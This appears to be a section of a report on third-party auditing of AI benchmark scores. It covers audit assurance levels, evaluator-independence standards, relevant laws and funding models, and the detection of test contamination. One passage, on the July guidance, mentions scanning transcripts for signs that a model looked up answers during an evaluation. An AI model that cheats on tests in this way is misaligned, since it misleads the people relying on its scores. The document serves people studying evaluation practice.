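Proposals for auditing AI developers borrow more from accounting than from computing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels that tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. A higher level means stronger evidence, and an auditor could conclude at any level that a company's practices are bad. The cost estimates are loose, as the paper acknowledges:

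| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees of the training | Cost | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements about it | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Subsets of the data, samples of the logs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | All the data, with cryptographic records of training | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
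| 4. Very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The proposal focuses on safety and security, with little on contamination. It recommends that auditors watch for models overfitted to known tests, and that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. It also suggests that auditors plant canary data so that they can detect a breach later. These measures protect an auditor's private tests, but they don't help certify a score on GPQA, whose questions have been public for years.

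The levels are still useful for thinking about how to certify a score. At level 1, the auditor would have to trust what the company says about its training data. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations, can detect cherry-picked results, and uses statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the one on sale. These checks would cover most of what a company claims when it reports a score, but not whether the model had prior exposure to the benchmark.

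Level 2 cannot rule out prior exposure because the auditor sees only part of the data and assumes that the rest is similar. Test questions are usually in one small file. If a developer has 200 datasets and one of them contains the benchmark, an auditor who receives ten at random has a 5% chance of getting that one, and the chance may be zero if the developer picks the ten.

Level 3 gives the auditor all the declared data, which would have been enough to find the GPQA questions in Soofi S but might not be enough to catch a developer that was hiding something. The paper's example of a level 3 conclusion is that records of computing use show no undisclosed training runs above an agreed threshold. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand worked solutions takes so little computing that it could easily fall below that threshold. Only level 4 is meant to detect relatively small hidden runs, and Brundage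 and colleagues consider it infeasible today.

### Standards for evaluators and for tests

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. The network's first standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. It sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and comes with a checklist. Evaluators have to state, for example, whether the developer controlled their organization or finances and whether any of their staff also work for the developer. Their payment can't depend on the findings. METR and Transluce have used the standard in published evaluations.

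In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, more than 100 people signed an open letter on how this should happen. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees, limits on confidentiality agreements and protection from retaliation. It says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. None of its five conditions mentions contamination, but an evaluator with that much access could search the training data for test questions.

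Other guidance deals with the tests. In early 2026, CAISI released AI 800-2, NIST's draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations, for public comment. That draft is the main basis for the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, Singapore and the EU. According to the July guidance, a model trained on a benchmark's contents or format may score higher than it would on unseen data, and keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk. The guidance also recommends restricting internet access and scanning transcripts for signs that a model looked up answers.

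The guidance tells evaluators to check that their early results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores and to investigate large differences, because hosting companies sometimes run a model badly. This is sensible for most evaluations, but it could mislead an auditor who is checking the developer's score and so can't use it as the standard of correctness. An auditor who keeps adjusting the set-up until the scores match, then stops, will tend to confirm whatever the developer claimed.

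OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators gives the most specific advice, which is to prefer private or newly written tasks and to test whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Using new or private tasks doesn't help with a score on an old public benchmark. Testing for reproduced details would produce some evidence, although a model that reproduces none may still have trained on the task.

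Another proposal would have a third party run every evaluation that a company wants to quote in a release announcement. The company would submit the model at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted, and the auditor would commit to publishing the results on release day. Companies, governments and donors would share the cost. The auditor would not depend on any one funder, and developers would have no seats on its board.

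This would stop companies from quietly changing their methods. Anthropic averaged its SWE-bench Verified score over 5 runs for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7, so even one company's figures are hard to compare. If the auditor published every test a company ordered, it would also be much harder for the company to publish only the best of many tries. But the proposal has no procedure for contamination, and a model that had memorized the answers would score just as well on the auditor's computers.

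### What laws and agreements require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Its safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could pose risks on a very large scale, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for an evaluator and found none. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about who should count as qualified and independent.

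As the International Network points out, the code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. Internal validity means that a result is true of the test conditions and doesn't come from a flawed method. One sign of it, according to the code's glossary, is that test data was kept out of training, for instance by respecting canary strings. This is the nearest thing to a legal rule against contamination, but it applies to evaluations of serious risks, so a company can sign the code and still advertise a contaminated mathematics score.

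In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but it does not require an audit. New York's RAISE Act also addresses severe harm. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, and that lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do.

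The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The agreement carries out an accord they signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards exist. Neither deadline concerns benchmark scores.

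The government also has a framework for evaluating which advanced models companies may release. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost nobody knows what the framework contains, even after a freedom-of-information request produced 132 pages of records. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it covers contamination.

None of the published rules requires anyone to audit an ordinary benchmark score. A company that knowingly advertised a false score might break general laws against deceptive advertising or misleading investors. But those laws apply only after the claim has been made, and a developer that hadn't noticed the contamination would have a good defense.

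A narrow safety audit could even leave buyers worse off. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. For instance, a company that has passed an audit of its security controls could call its model "independently audited" on the same page as scores no auditor has examined.

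### Paying the auditor

An auditor who depends on the audited company for income has a reason to be lenient. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result doesn't solve this, since the auditor may still hope for another contract or for continued access. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

Accounting rules treat a client as a possible threat to independence when it supplies more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. AI has very few large developers. An auditor that worked only for the six White House signatories and earned equal fees from them would get 16.7% of its fees from each, which is above both limits, so it would need either other work or a looser rule.

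Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would have a new body fund and accredit evaluators. Either plan would stop a company from rewarding or punishing its own auditor. But if the Forum controlled the fund, auditors would still depend on the industry as a whole, so who controls the money matters as much as who provides it. The TPC shows that having the audited company pay can work if rivals see enough to challenge a lenient auditor.

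Auditors can be tied to a developer through employment as well as money. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the AEF-1 checklist covers only evaluators who work for the developer "simultaneously", which leaves out people who have just left the company or are about to join it. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company, and the answer to the checklist question was still "No". METR disclosed the conflict anyway, although the question didn't require it to.

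An auditor's ties to competitors matter especially for benchmark scores, because a high score is valuable mainly in comparison with other companies' scores. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. As Bak-Coleman notes, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing product help discuss a guideline, but not vote on the related recommendations. An auditor in Goodfire's position could similarly help design a test without judging the result.

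Strict independence rules would exclude many qualified people, since many of them have worked for AI companies or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. Where a waiting period would be too restrictive, recent employees could do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor who has no shares in the company.

The strictest independence rules should apply to auditors who search confidential training data, because nobody outside can repeat their search. Independence matters less for re-running a benchmark if the auditor publishes the logs, since anyone can then check them and repeat the test on the same API.

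### When the company redacts the evidence

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR had seen this evidence, but readers have to take its conclusion largely on trust.

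The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow temporary redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic could probably have fitted its reason into one of those categories. The time limit is a more useful protection than the list of permitted reasons, because auditors have to be more careful when they know that the evidence will eventually become public. Brundage and colleagues propose another partial remedy, which is to give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

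Redaction should be less of an obstacle to auditing a benchmark score. An auditor could report that the training data contained exact copies of 14 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions without revealing anything else about the data. The developer could reasonably keep the surrounding documents secret, but not how the auditor searched or which datasets were left out, because nobody could judge what a count of zero meant without that information.

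### Cost and delay

Brundage and colleagues estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level, which covers a broad look at a system's safety. Checking only scores could cost less. At the illustrative prices used earlier, running GPQA Diamond and a 500-task coding benchmark 16 times each and searching all of Olmo 3's training data would cost less than $200,000 in total for computing, plus the auditor's time. Searching a larger model's data would cost more, but the developer would also have spent more on training.

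A large developer can easily afford the audit, but a university or a small company might spend more on it than on the model. Benchmarks can lose participants because of such costs. Companies now rarely publish new TPC-C results, and people often cite the expense of a full test as one reason. It would make sense to require the full audit only when a lot depends on the score, and to accept a re-run with public logs otherwise.

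Delay is a more serious problem for companies that release a new model every few weeks. Most tests can be re-run within a week, but a level 2 audit takes months, and by then customers may have moved on to the next version. But auditors could do much of the work earlier, since a developer has most of its pretraining data long before the model is finished, and they could search each new dataset as it arrives. A company can also publish a result while others are still examining it, as in the TPC's 60-day challenge period, as long as the result is marked as under review.

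An audit can also go out of date. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system may behave differently today than when it passed an evaluation last month. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and configuration, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes. This would work well for benchmark scores, because it is easy to define when a version has changed. The developer would still have to announce each change, or serve the model in a way that lets customers detect it.

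### Access is not evidence

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading companies promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators see how they train, test and deploy models, much as an employee could. But an evaluator can have that access without learning whether a particular claim is true, an objection summed up by the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

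The developers of Soofi S had complete access to their own data and still missed the GPQA questions in it. If an embedded auditor had interviewed them, they would have sincerely said that the data contained only practice questions.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading AI evaluations as scientists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. An auditor who searched the pretraining data for 13-word matches can support a claim about verbatim copies in pretraining, but not about reworded questions or the problems used in reinforcement learning, even if the auditor was allowed to see much more.

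Apollo Research proposes building each assessment around specific claims by the developer, which the evaluator then tries to verify or falsify. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. For contamination, this would mean fixing the list of benchmarks, the datasets and the threshold for a match in advance, so neither side can change them after an unwelcome finding.

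Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI safety is ready for this kind of auditing, because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Her objection applies much less to benchmark scores. "80% on GPQA Diamond, averaged over 16 runs" is a precise claim about a fixed set of questions that an auditor can test. Prior exposure is harder to define, since people disagree about whether a similar exercise counts, but an auditor can settle that for one benchmark by writing down a definition before the search. Scores may therefore be a good place for this young profession to start, even though almost all current laws, standards and funding are for safety.
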